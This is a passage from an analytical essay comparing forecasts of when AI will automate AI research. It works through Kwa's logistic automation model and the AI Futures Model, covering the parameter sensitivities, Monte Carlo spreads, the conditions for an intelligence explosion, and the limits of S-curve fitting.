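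There are also reasons for Kwa's path. Chip factories and power plants take years to build, and a company can't keep multiplying its spending by 2.6 each year once it is spending a large part of what investors can raise. Kwa says his figures are consistent with Epoch's near-term estimates and roughly follow the AI Futures Model's after 2030. But a forecaster who thinks 90% automation would persuade investors to provide more money should move the growth in computing power closer to its 2026 rate. Using the full 2026 rate brings the date back to the end of 2031.

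### Why the loop doesn't explode

Many discussions of AI automating AI research are about an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement in software makes the next come sooner even without more chips. The growth equation gives an exact condition for this. If labour and computing power stay fixed, g_L and g_C are zero and r is v × g_S, so

d(ln g_S)/dt = (αvf − β) × g_S

Software progress accelerates only if αvf is greater than β. Since f can't exceed 1, this requires αv to be greater than β. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, αv is 0.07 and β is 0.65, so αv is about a ninth of what it would need to be. Even the most favorable values in those ranges (α = 0.35, 1/v = 1.5, β = 0.3) give an αv of only 0.23, which is still less than β, so no combination of them produces an explosion.

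The first published version of METR's note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* described faster-than-exponential growth as impossible in the model unless its inputs also grew faster than exponentially. Kwa later changed this to say that growth happens to be slower than exponential, partly because of his choice of parameters. The correction is right, since a large enough α or a small enough β would make growth faster than exponential. His model is therefore not evidence against an intelligence explosion, because he ruled one out when he chose the parameter ranges and left out improvements in research taste.

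Leaving out the rising difficulty of research can badly distort a forecast. The AI Futures Project found that its timelines model for *AI 2027* had implicitly left it out. In that model, if AI permanently doubled the pace of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever. Under Kwa's equation with β at 0.65, permanently doubling research effort eventually makes software only 2.9 times as efficient as it would otherwise be. If efficiency grows fivefold a year, that is a lead of about eight months. The group corrected the error and lowered its estimates of how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. Together, these changes moved its forecast for a superhuman coder about two years later.

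### Why labour's share matters little

Economists disagree about how much extra researchers could make up for scarce chips, so Kwa's range for labour's share is wide, from 12% to 35%. One might expect this range to add a lot of uncertainty, because automation affects research only through labour.

But changing the share from 12% to 35%, with everything else at its middle value, moves 99% automation only from March 2033 to December 2032. Kwa's explanation is that labour and computing power are both growing quickly. The central path shows how closely they match:

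| | Growth in labour per remaining human task, L/(1−f) | Growth in computing power, C |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 2.8x a year | 2.6x a year |
| End of 2028 | 4.2x | 2.6x |
| Start of 2031 | 2.0x | 2.0x |
| Start of 2033 | 1.9x | 1.9x |

The share sets how much weight each column gets, so changing it makes little difference when the columns are nearly equal. The labour column is much larger than the other only in the late 2020s, when companies are still doubling their staff and automation is spreading fast.

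This is partly a coincidence of the paths Kwa chose. If computing power stopped growing, labour would be the only input still increasing, and a forecaster would need to know labour's share much more precisely. A forecaster would also need that precision if AI companies cut back on hiring because they needed fewer people.

The effect on the date is small, but labour and chips still contribute unequally. Between January 2026 and early 2033, labour per remaining human task grows about 730-fold and computing power about 280-fold. After the exponents are applied, computing power multiplies research by 48, while hiring multiplies it by 1.7 and automation by 2.4. Kwa notices the same imbalance in his simulations, where the contribution of computing power rises relative to that of labour. This happens even though each human or AI coder has much less computing power than today in runs that reach 99%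 automation around 2030, and about the same amount in runs that reach it around 2035.

### How the AI Futures Model differs

The AI Futures Project traces this kind of model back to Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and to GATE. Both divide research into many tasks, which AI automates as effective compute grows, and the extra labour speeds up software progress. With Davidson's original inputs, the Full Takeoff Model put human-level AI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and updating those inputs moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s without changing the model's structure.

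The AI Futures Model follows the same design but splits research into more steps. People and AI share the coding tasks, and their combined labour, together with chips, determines how many experiments a company can run. The model multiplies the number of experiments by research taste, which measures how much the company learns from each one, to get research effort. This effort improves software, subject to the same rising difficulty as in Kwa's equation. Better software raises effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

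The group divides the future into three stages. In the first, AI automates coding and progress depends mainly on how fast experiments get built. The second runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, as AI catches up with the best people at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers until it approaches the limits of intelligence. The same formulas apply throughout, but different terms matter at each stage.

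Research taste matters so much because it gets more value from the same chips. In August 2026 Eli Lifland estimated that a top researcher gets 4 times as much value from each experiment as a median one, up from his earlier estimate of 3.7 times. By that estimate, if AI raised a company's average taste from the median to the top, research would speed up fourfold with no extra computing power. In Kwa's model, raising automation from 37.5% to 99% yields only a 2.4-fold gain.

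In the AI Futures Model, improvements in research taste can also produce the explosion that Kwa's ranges exclude. In the December 2025 version, with Lifland's parameters, these improvements alone made successive doublings of research speed come faster in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before. Most of this effect comes after AI can already do the research, so it affects how quickly superintelligence follows more than when automation arrives. Kwa treats early research taste as part of the planning involved in coding and ignores later taste, which is reasonable for a forecast that stops at 99%. But if taste improves early, his date will be too late.

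### Which simplifications delay the date

Kwa describes his assumptions as deliberately conservative, and says that only his treatment of labour and computing power makes timelines shorter than in the AI Futures Model. The simplifications are more mixed than that:

| Kwa's simplification | In the AI Futures Model | Effect on Kwa's date |
|---|---|---|
| AI never automates everything | AI eventually does all coding | Later |
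| No separate research taste | Taste improves and speeds up research | Later |
| Extra work on one task can't replace work on another | It can, to a small degree | Depends on the starting data |
| Automated work takes no time | AI starts out somewhat faster than people and speeds up | Earlier |
| Labour and chips can replace each other without limit | Slight complements | Earlier |
| Better software takes effect at once | A company must first train a new AI | Earlier |

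Whether the curve can reach full automation makes by far the largest difference. The AI Futures Model's curve for coding has a ceiling of 105%. Applying that ceiling to Kwa's f, with the same starting fraction and middle values, brings 99% automation forward from early 2033 to early 2030. Almost all of those three years come from removing most of the long tail between 90% and 99%, rather than from stronger feedback. Kwa calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary, which is fair, but a ceiling of exactly 100% is an equally strong assumption in the other direction.

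**Substitution between tasks.** Kwa assumes that extra work on one task never makes up for too little on another. The AI Futures Model lets it compensate slightly, using a substitution parameter of −2, where 0 gives a Cobb-Douglas function and minus infinity rules out substitution. If AI labour is plentiful, parallel uplift is (1−f)^(−1.5) instead of Kwa's 1/(1−f). At 90% automation (f = 0.9), the uplift is 32x instead of 10x.

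Kwa's model rules out substitution, which makes the forecast later if the forecaster has measured the automated fraction f directly, but earlier if they have inferred it from uplift. If AI could do 37.5% of the work in January 2026, allowing for substitution strengthens the feedback and brings 99% automation forward by about four months. But people usually infer f from uplift. An uplift of 1.6x implies 37.5% automation in Kwa's model and only 27% with substitution, because each automated task then helps more. Starting from 27% delays the date by about seven months, even after counting the stronger feedback.

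The economists Jones and Tonetti reach a more pessimistic conclusion about weak substitution in the whole economy. They estimate that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, so automation shifts tasks from slow-improving people to fast-improving machines. Economic growth in their model accelerates, but remarkably slowly, because the tasks that still depend on people act as weak links. Kwa's model also has weak links, which are a large part of why its feedback is so mild. He still reaches 99% within a decade because he assumes that AI research will be much easier to automate than most work. A commenter who added further bottlenecks to his model found that they delayed the date by perhaps two years.

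AI agents take time to run, and they use chips that researchers could have used for experiments. Ignoring this makes Kwa's date earlier, but by less than nine months, since removing the feedback entirely would delay it by nine months.

In a Cobb-Douglas function of labour and chips, unlimited labour would produce unlimited progress even with a fixed number of chips. Lifland considers this implausible, so the AI Futures Model treats labour and chips as slight complements, with a substitution parameter of about −0.15. Kwa replies that an infinite workforce could carry out training runs by hand, which may be true but has little bearing on forecasts for 2032.

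His other, stronger reply is that the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold over the forecast period. The ratio stays roughly level in simulations that reach 99% around 2034. On the central path it changes by a factor of less than 3, so the two functions should give similar dates. The choice of function matters much more in the AI Futures Model, because once AI does all the coding, the supply of coding labour no longer depends on people and can grow far faster than the supply of chips.

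**Training delays.** In Kwa's equations, a better algorithm raises the automation fraction as soon as someone finds it. In practice, companies must first train a new AI with it, which can take months. The AI Futures Project began simulating the leading company's training runs in August 2026 and found that this somewhat slowed the later stages of progress. Before 99% automation, a constant delay would do little harm to Kwa's forecast, because his starting automation fraction already reflects the AI that companies have trained. A delay matters more when progress speeds up, because researchers are then working with AI that is further behind the best known algorithms.

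## How uncertain parameters become a spread of dates

Kwa gives a range for most of his inputs, because nobody has measured the automation fraction or its growth well. The width of the resulting range of dates depends on which inputs are uncertain, how far away the threshold is, and whether errors in different inputs tend to occur together. Forecasters can work out much of this from the straight-line formula with arithmetic, but they need a simulation once growth speeds up or slows down.

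### Errors in the start and errors in the slope

With L standing for the logit of the automation fraction, the arrival-date formula is

t* = t0 + (L* − L0)/r

Suppose a forecaster has overestimated the starting logit by ΔL and the slope by Δr. If both errors are small, the true date is later than the forecast by about

ΔL/r + (t* − t0) × Δr/r

The term for the starting error doesn't contain the threshold, so that error shifts the forecast date by the same number of months whether the threshold is 50% or 99% automation. The term for the slope error is proportional to the whole wait, so overestimating the slope by 10% makes the predicted wait about 10% too short.

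With Kwa's central values (a start of 37.5% and a slope of 0.9 logits a year), the exact figures are:

| Threshold | Forecast wait | Delay if the true start is 25% | Delay if the true slope is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 months | 8 months | 2 months |
| 90% | 3.0 years | 8 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 5.7 years | 8 months | 19 months |
| 99.9% | 8.2 years | 8 months | 28 months |

So for a 50% threshold, unlike 99%, today's level matters more than the slope.

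### Why the late side is longer

The date depends on dividing by the slope, so a symmetrical range of slopes gives a lopsided range of dates. Suppose the slope follows a bell curve centred on 0.9 logits a year with a standard deviation of 0.2. It then has a 10% chance of being below 0.64 and a 10% chance of being above 1.16. Dividing the 5.1 logits still to go by these slopes gives a 10th percentile of 4.4 years, a median of 5.7 and a 90th percentile of 7.9. The 90th percentile is 2.3 years after the median, and the 10th is only 1.3 years before it.

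The skew grows quickly with the uncertainty. If the standard deviation is 0.4, the median stays at 5.7 years, but the 10th percentile moves ten months earlier, to 3.6 years, and the 90th percentile moves more than five years later, to 13.2 years. The slope also has about a 1% chance of being zero or negative, in which case AI never reaches 99%.

New evidence can therefore make a forecaster less sure of the date. When a reader asked whether another year of data should narrow its range for the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project answered that it should on average, but that evidence for a later date could widen the range. In the straight-line case, for example, if a year of data lowered the estimated slope from 0.9 to 0.6 and left the percentage error unchanged, the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles would grow from 3.5 years to 5.3.

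### Kwa's ranges on a straight line

If effective compute keeps growing thirteenfold a year, the ends and middles of Kwa's ranges for the starting fraction and for the slowness of automation, 1/v, give the following dates for 99% automation:

| Slowness, 1/v | Start at 25% | Start at 37.5% | Start at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | April 2029 | December 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2.85 | April 2032 | September 2031 | February 2031 |
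| 4.2 | April 2035 | May 2034 | July 2033 |

Slowness affects the date more than the starting fraction does. Varying slowness moves the date by more than five years in the middle column, while varying the starting fraction moves it by little more than one year in the middle row. David Rein's narrower range for slowness, which starts at 2.1, would put the earliest date in the middle column at March 2030 instead of December 2028.

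The dates in each column are evenly spaced, without the skew just described. The wait is proportional to 1/v, where v is the automation velocity, and Kwa put his range on 1/v. If he had put it on v, the same two limits would have a midpoint of v = 0.45, which gives 99% automation in May 2030, about 15 months before the table's central date. The median therefore depends on whether he puts the range on v or 1/v, and nothing in the data favours either choice.

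### Drawing the parameters at random

The table's nine combinations aren't equally likely, and the table leaves out the other uncertain inputs. Monte Carlo simulation deals with both problems. In each run, the computer draws a value for every uncertain parameter, solves the equations forward from January 2026, and records the date on which f passes 99%. Over many runs, the 10th percentile is the date by which f has passed 99% in a tenth of them.

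Each graph in the METR note shows 40 runs. Most reach 99% by the early to mid-2030s, but 40 runs are too few to say much about the extremes, since only four lie beyond the 90th percentile. Even the median of 40 runs would shift by several months with new random draws.

Kwa uses triangular distributions, in which the probability rises in a straight line from zero at the lower limit to a peak, then falls in a straight line to zero at the upper limit. With the peak in the middle, 80% of the draws for 1/v fall between 2.1 and 3.6, only 2% fall in the top tenth of the range, and none exceed 4.2. In the constant-growth case, uncertainty in 1/v alone gives the arrival date a standard deviation of 1.10 years, while uncertainty in today's automation fraction alone gives 0.24 years. The two errors are independent, so their variances add, and the combined standard deviation is 1.12 years. Learning today's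 automation fraction exactly would therefore reduce the standard deviation by about ten days.

Other forecasters avoid hard limits. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* estimates when AI will arrive from how well it imitates human text. One parameter is how many times as much text people need as an ideal judge to recognise AI writing, which Epoch AI considers perhaps the most subjective input. Epoch AI gave this parameter a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm follows a bell curve, and used an internal poll to inform the median of 53.1 and 85th percentile of 290. The distribution has no upper limit, and about one draw in a hundred is above 2,000.

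In Kwa's model, the shape of the distribution matters less than whether its limits are absolute. A lognormal distribution with the same 10th and 90th percentiles for 1/v would put only about 2% of draws above 4.2. But when people give a range for a quantity they know little about, they often mean that the true value is probably inside it. If 1.5 and 4.2 were the 10th and 90th percentiles instead of absolute limits, 1/v would be above 4.2 in a tenth of the runs.

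Kwa gives no range for three of his eight assumptions: the present growth of software efficiency, and the future paths of labour and computing power. The first omission is odd, because he names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties behind timelines. On the straight line, with the other inputs at their central values, software growth of 3x a year instead of 5x would move 99% automation to early 2033, and 8x would move it to October 2030.

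### Whether errors come together

Kwa draws each parameter independently, except for α and ζ, the exponents on labour and computing power. He draws their total and labour's share of it, then calculates both exponents from these, so a high total tends to raise both.

Drawing the parameters independently makes extreme dates rare. The chance that a triangular draw lands in the worst tenth of its range is one in 50. The chance that three independent parameters all do so in the same run is one in 125,000. If the three always moved together, the chance would still be one in 50.

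In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced its 33-parameter model, the AI Futures Project says it deliberately correlated the parameters for how fast AI improves at coding with those for research taste. This affects how quickly research speeds up after coding is automated. In 17% of all simulations, improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of research speed take at least about a third less time than the last, as in the group's *AI 2027* model. Among simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, the figure was 35%.

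Lifland explained the connection between the two periods in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview about *AI 2027*. Much of the uncertainty in both is about how much capability a given amount of computing power and research produces. If automating coding takes little computing power and research, automating the rest of AI research probably will too. Kokotajlo is less sure, because if coding takes longer to automate, companies will have accumulated far more chips by then, which could make the next stage very fast.

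This disagreement affects the spread of dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose arrival depends on the sum of two waits. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 years for the wait until the Automated Coder and 1 year for the stage after it. The total then has a standard deviation of 2.2 years if the two waits are independent, 3 years if they rise and fall together, and 1 year if a longer first wait always means a shorter second one.

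### Which parameters matter in Kwa's simulation

The straight line leaves out the growing difficulty of research and the slowdown in computing power and hiring that Kwa assumes after 2029. Solving his full equations with one parameter at a time at each end of its range, and the others in the middle, gives these dates:

| Parameter | Range, from early to late | 99% at the early end | 99% at the late end |
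|---|---|---|---|
| Slowness, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 | December 2028 | early 2038 |
| Difficulty exponent, β | 0.3 to 1 | early 2030 | mid-2035 |
| Automation fraction, January 2026 | 50% to 25% | early 2032 | early 2034 |
| Labour's share | 35% to 12% | December 2032 | March 2033 |

With every parameter at its middle value, the date is early 2033. The fastest value of 1/v still gives December 2028, as it did with the straight line, but the slowest now gives early 2038 instead of May 2034. Slow runs last well into the 2030s, when slower growth in computing power and staff delays them further. The AI Futures Project gives the same explanation for the long right tail in its own model. The slower growth in these inputs therefore brings back the skew that Kwa avoided by putting his range on 1/v.

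Kwa's own sensitivity analysis varies one parameter while drawing the rest at random, and plots the median date. It gives the same ranking, with 1/v and β delaying automation most and the others having modest effects. At a β of 0.9, the median is in 2034. Raising 1/v moves the median into 2036 only above 3.6, which corresponds to 37-fold growth in effective compute per logit.

High slowness alone can push the date past 2036, although he concludes that this would also need high β. By his own figures, a slowness somewhat above 3.6 is enough to put the median in 2036, so about half of such runs finish later even though their other parameters are ordinary. With a symmetrical triangular distribution, about one draw in ten is above 3.6, so dates after 2036 are still unlikely in his model.

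### When each doubling is easier than the last

The AI Futures Model has a parameter, the doubling difficulty growth factor (d), that could have a larger effect than any in Kwa's model. It applies when the AI Futures Model uses time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. Each doubling of the time horizon takes d times as many tenfold increases in effective compute as the previous doubling. The horizon grows exponentially with the number of tenfold increases if d is 1, and faster than exponentially if d is below 1, because each doubling then takes fewer of them than the last.

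If the first doubling takes c, then n doublings take

c × (1 + d + d² + … + d^(n−1)) = c × (1 − d^n)/(1 − d)

If d is below 1, the sum never exceeds c/(1 − d), no matter how many doublings it includes, so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of effective compute.

Getting from Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes to 125 years takes about 19 doublings. Lifland's median for the current doubling time in the December 2025 model was 5.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long and effective compute grows steadily, the waits are:

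| d | Wait for a 125-year horizon | Wait for an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 years | never |
| 0.99 | 8.0 years | 46 years |
| 0.95 | 5.7 years | 9.2 years |
| 0.9 | 4.0 years | 4.6 years |
| 0.85 | 2.9 years | 3.1 years |

The full model spreads the dates further, because computing power and labour grow more slowly in later years, which delays late dates even more. As a result, changing d alone can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The size of the effect of d depends on the other settings. With Kokotajlo's settings, changing to exponential growth delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. In the group's simpler model of April 2025, the same change delayed a superhuman coder by 20 months, from January 2027 to September 2028.

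The value of d also affects how much other inputs matter. Raising the required horizon tenfold, to 1,250 years, adds 18 months if d is 1 but only two months if d is 0.9, because by then the horizon is rising almost vertically. An error in today's horizon also shifts the dates less when d is lower. A reader who examined the April 2025 model found that its dates hardly depended on how long a task AI could do at the time, and faster-than-exponential growth was a major reason.

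Lifland's main argument for a value below 1 is that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. On his interpretation, its time horizon would then be infinite, which steady exponential growth can never reach. He also thinks that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one minute to five, because an AI that can plan and correct its mistakes over a century already has most of the skills it needs. He now gives faster-than-exponential growth a 90% chance, up from 45% in the 2025 model.

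He finds it much harder to say how far below 1 the parameter d should be. To set it, he estimated the relative difficulty of various jumps in horizon without looking at what they implied for d, then fitted the formula to his estimates. He also gave some weight to past data, although he told AXRP that his belief in eventual faster growth hardly depends on them. The data therefore do little to constrain d, which can move the forecast by two decades.

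A physicist among the group's readers rejected the idea of an infinite horizon. He pointed out that chess programs surpassed people long ago and still can't solve infinitely long puzzles. He estimated that a human programmer does at most about ten years of uninterrupted programming in a career, so an AI could be superhuman at a finite horizon, perhaps even one month at 80% reliability. Kokotajlo replied that combining an exponential trend with a lower requirement was reasonable, and that the model allows it.

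This reply undermines the later part of the range from 2028 to 2049. Someone who sets d to 1 because AI needn't have an infinite horizon to replace programmers has little reason to keep a requirement of 125 years. If they require one working month instead, the horizon has to double 8.5 times from 27 minutes, which takes 3.9 years at a constant 5.5 months per doubling. With d at 0.9 and a requirement of 125 years, the wait is 4.0 years. Two people who disagree about what a time horizon means can therefore expect the Automated Coder at almost the same time. The much later dates come from combining a d of 1 with a requirement of 125 years. A sensitivity analysis that changes one parameter at a time can't show this.

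### Three forecasters and their tails

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues relied on time horizons less and gave the most weight to coding uplift. Their ranges for the Automated Coder remained very different. Counting the months from their forecast in mid-August makes the shapes easier to compare:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Median ÷ 10th | 90th ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
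| Kokotajlo | 5 months | 15 months | 44 months | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Halstead | 5 months | 29 months | 281 months | 5.8 | 9.7 |
| Lifland | 10 months | 41 months | 530 months | 4.1 | 12.9 |

Kokotajlo's range is symmetrical in ratios: the wait is as likely to be less than a third of his median as more than about three times it. We would expect this if progress turned out to be faster or slower than he thinks by some factor. Halstead's and Lifland's ranges have much longer tails, even when measured in ratios. If uplift had to rise from 2x to 20x and took until October 2070, Lifland's 90th percentile, AI's contribution would double only about once every ten years. A date that late is easier to explain by a chance that progress stalls than by an error in the estimate of today's growth rate.

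Part of the tails comes from judgements that forecasters make after running the simulation. In December 2025, Lifland's model gave a 90th percentile of 2062, and he moved it to 2085 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. In August, Halstead's simulation gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. He thought this was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

In August, by contrast, Kokotajlo made his forecast slightly narrower than the model's, because extrapolating time horizons, uplift and revenue had given him nearly the same date. The agreement deserves some weight, since he chose the inputs before calculating the results. But he chose them all himself, and the group concedes that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. The three methods also share the rest of the model, so an error there would affect all three results.

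### Should Kwa's range be wider?

When Kwa published his model, Lifland objected that it seemed implausibly confident of 99% automation before 2040. The full equations support his description of the model as confident. Even with slowness at its upper limit, the model reaches 99% automation in early 2038 if the other inputs are at their middle values, so only runs with several unfavourable draws reach it after 2040.

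Kwa replied that his overall view was more uncertain than the model, though he hadn't worked out probabilities. He defended the narrower range by arguing that uplift is better evidence about automation than time horizons are. On his assumption that AI's share of AI research rose from at most 20% to 37.5% during 2025, the automation fraction rose by at least 0.876 logits. If there was little uplift before 2025 and substantial uplift in 2026, the curve must be steep, and he argued that forecasters should give less weight to dates as late as 2049.

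The inference is sound, but it needs a good measurement of uplift. Kwa said he thought parallel uplift was somewhere between 1.4x and 2.5x, which he called an educated guess. Keeping 20% as the figure for the start of 2025 and extending the resulting line gives:

| Uplift, start of 2026 | Automation fraction | Logits gained in 2025 | 99% automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 29% | 0.47 | September 2037 |
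| 1.6x | 37.5% | 0.88 | October 2031 |
| 1.8x | 44% | 1.16 | February 2030 |
| 2.5x | 60% | 1.79 | May 2028 |

The AI Futures Project corrected its uplift estimate from 1.6x to 1.8x, and that change alone moves the date by 20 months. Kwa's full range of guesses gives dates spread over more than nine years, compared with less than seven in the table of his parameter ranges at constant growth. The spread is wider because the same uplift figure sets both the start and the slope. If uplift was low, AI has further to go and is also moving more slowly. Kwa's simulation leaves out this effect because it draws the start and the slope independently.

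These are the latest dates each uplift allows, because 20% was an upper limit. If AI could do only 10% of the work at the start of 2025, an uplift of 1.6x gives 99% automation in January 2029. Kwa is therefore right that firm evidence of substantial recent growth would make the late 2040s hard to defend, as long as the trend continued. He acknowledged this condition, saying the remaining uncertainty was whether later automation would be as easy as the early stages.

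His calculation also shows the problem of measuring effective compute. He equated the gain of 0.876 logits with a 45-fold rise in effective compute, but his model uses growth of 13-fold a year. The 45-fold figure gives a slowness of 4.3, just outside his range, and the 13-fold figure gives 2.9. Each slowness gives the same slope against time when paired with its own growth rate. But someone who combined the slowness of 4.3 with 13-fold growth would get 0.59 logits a year and put 99% automation in 2034 instead of 2031.

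Lifland still doubted that uplift could give much tighter ranges, because there was so little evidence about its level or trend. He accepted that it might give similar or slightly better ones, and the two agreed that it could plausibly be the better basis by the end of 2026.

One commenter argued that a precise model encourages overconfidence, so a modeller should err towards including uncertainty. Kwa answered that nobody should artificially widen a model's intervals to match a more uncertain overall view. He thought a mismatch probably comes from factors the model leaves out, and the modeller has to decide whether they are worth adding. This seems right for a research model, because widening the range for 1/v would hide the source of the doubt. But a reader who wants a probability for 2040 then needs a second estimate that includes those factors, and Kwa didn't give one.

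An earlier exercise with the Direct Approach model, which isn't logistic, shows why it is necessary to compare different forecasters' inputs. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* ran the model with inputs from Epoch AI and from two panels in a forecasting tournament. The median date for transformative AI was 2036 with Epoch AI's inputs, 2052 with the experts' and 2065 with those of the superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. Epoch AI expected spending to grow by 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters expected 6% to 11%. Because these ranges don't overlap, running more simulations with one group's range would not have revealed the other group's date.

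## When the curve itself may be wrong

Each run of Kwa's simulation draws new parameters, but every run assumes that automation follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and that computing power keeps growing. If either assumption is wrong, the true date could fall far outside the range of simulated dates, and widening the parameter ranges wouldn't fix that.

### Why early data can't show the ceiling

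A logistic curve with ceiling K has the formula

f = K/(1 + e^(−x))

While f is far below the ceiling K, the logistic curve is close to exponential, and the ceiling hardly affects it. Suppose two curves start out alike, but the first has a ceiling of 100% and the second a ceiling of 60%. Only the first will ever pass 99%, but when it reaches 9%, the second is at 8.5%, and when it reaches 23%, the second is at 20%. Nobody has measured the automation of AI research precisely enough to detect a gap of three points.

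Fitting curves to data makes the problem worse, because faster early growth can offset a lower ceiling. The three curves below all pass through 37.5% in January 2026 while rising at 21 percentage points a year, the level and speed that Kwa's central values imply:

| January | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 95% | Ceiling 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | 19% | 16% |
| 2026 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 2027 | 60% | 59% | 53% |
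| 2028 | 78% | 77% | 58% |
| 2029 | 90% | 87% | 60% |
| 2032 | 99% | 94% | 60% |

All three curves also fit Kwa's belief that AI could do at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025. By January 2027 the 100% and 60% curves are seven points apart. That is the difference between a parallel uplift of 2.5x and one of 2.1x, and estimates made in 2026 differ by far more.

A reliable measurement above a proposed ceiling would rule that ceiling out. If AI is speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by 1.7x, which implies an automation fraction of about 85%, a ceiling of 60% is already impossible. But for a forecast of 99% automation, the ceilings that are difficult to rule out are those just below 100%. The curve with a 95% ceiling stays within about three percentage points of Kwa's until 2029, when people do only about a tenth of the work.

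### Ceilings of 100% and 105%

If the ceiling is above 100%, such as the AI Futures Model's 105% for coding, the curve is still rising when it reaches 100%, and the forecaster stops it there.

To reach a fraction f*, the curve needs

x = ln(f*/(K − f*))

If K is 100%, full automation requires dividing by zero, so x would have to be infinite. If K is 105%, x only has to reach ln(1/0.05), or 3.0. With a start of 37.5% and x rising by 0.9 a year, the dates are:

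| Ceiling | 90% automation | 99% automation | 100% automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | September 2029 | never | never |
| 100% | January 2029 | September 2031 | never |
| 101% | December 2028 | December 2030 | September 2031 |
| 105% | August 2028 | October 2029 | December 2029 |
| 110% | May 2028 | March 2029 | April 2029 |

No data we could collect today would distinguish a ceiling of 100% from one of 101%. But a curve with a ceiling of 101% reaches full automation in 2031, while one with a ceiling of 100% never reaches it. Whether full automation has a date at all therefore depends on what the forecaster assumes about the ceiling. The choice of ceiling matters much less for 90% automation, where all five dates fall within a year and a half.

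For coding, a ceiling above 100% seems the more natural assumption. People do all of this work now, so no coding task is beyond an intelligent system, and it would be strange if AI kept improving forever without mastering the last few. The case is weaker for research as a whole, because researchers take on new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones. If the new work is counted, the automated share may never reach 100%, even if AI can do everything that researchers did in 2025.

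### How well S-curve forecasts have done before the midpoint

Forecasters in other fields have tried to estimate the ceiling from the data. Modis and Alain Debecker tested how well this works by making some 35,000 fits to simulated data, varying the random error in each point and how much of the curve the data covered (Modis, 1994, *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*). As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence.

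This result is discouraging for forecasts of 99% automation. A forecaster at the halfway mark with good data might estimate a ceiling of 100%, but the true ceiling could be anywhere from 80% to 120%. If it is 80%, AI never reaches 99% automation, and if it is 120%, AI gets there sooner than in the AI Futures Model. The data on AI research also fall well short of Modis's conditions. Kwa's range for the automation fraction in January 2026 is 25% to 50%, an error of a third either side of the midpoint on a single data point.

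After two decades of working with S-curves, Modis (2007) warned in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* that every fitting program tends to make the curve flatten too early and too low, and that noisier data make this worse. He compensates by fitting the same data several times with different weights and keeping the highest reasonable ceiling. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later, which he put down to bad luck because the miss was within his expected error.

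Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, found the same bias in a model used to predict sales of new products. The estimated ceiling was often close to the number of buyers so far. Across twelve innovations, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5% with each 10% rise in the number of buyers. In simulations that resembled real marketing data, the estimate could be 20% too low even when the model was correct. The error was larger when the data were noisy, had few points or ended far below the ceiling.

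A more flexible curve does not necessarily fix this. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added free parameters to the curves for six innovations, the estimates shifted even more as new data came in. The data contained too little information to estimate that many parameters. Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem reached a similar conclusion about the total number of infections in an epidemic. In *Limits of Predicting Epidemic Outbreaks*, they showed that a logistic curve can fit the cases so far very well and still predict later ones badly, whichever algorithm produces the prediction.

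Kwa and the AI Futures Project avoid the bias by fixing the ceiling in advance. This is probably the better choice, since two or three rough measurements of automation aren't enough to estimate it. But a fixed ceiling adds nothing to the spread of Kwa's dates. A forecaster who gave a 20% chance to ceilings below 99% would have to give at least a 20% chance that automation never reaches 99%, and the 90th percentile would then have no date.

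Modis's main condition for using an S-curve is that something is growing towards a definite limit. His forecasts also assume "natural circumstances", meaning that the kinds of events that happened while the data accumulated will keep happening. When marketers asked him what would happen if a competitor launched a powerful new product, he replied that competitors had often done that before, so the curve already allowed for it. Likewise, an AI trend measured during years of regular breakthroughs will continue only if breakthroughs keep coming.

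### A sigmoid through METR's time horizons

METR fitted an exponential to its time horizons and reported that an S-curve would reach its inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, only in the distant future. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic S-curve to the same horizons against release dates. They used the 15 models that METR counted as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

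Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups measured error. METR minimised squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so missing a four-minute horizon by half counts as much as missing a two-hour horizon by half. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so missing a two-hour horizon by 10% adds 144 (12 minutes squared), while missing a four-minute horizon by 50% adds only 4. The newest few models therefore determine almost the whole curve, and their horizons had been rising roughly in a straight line. The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because METR's curve wasn't fitted to minimise that error.

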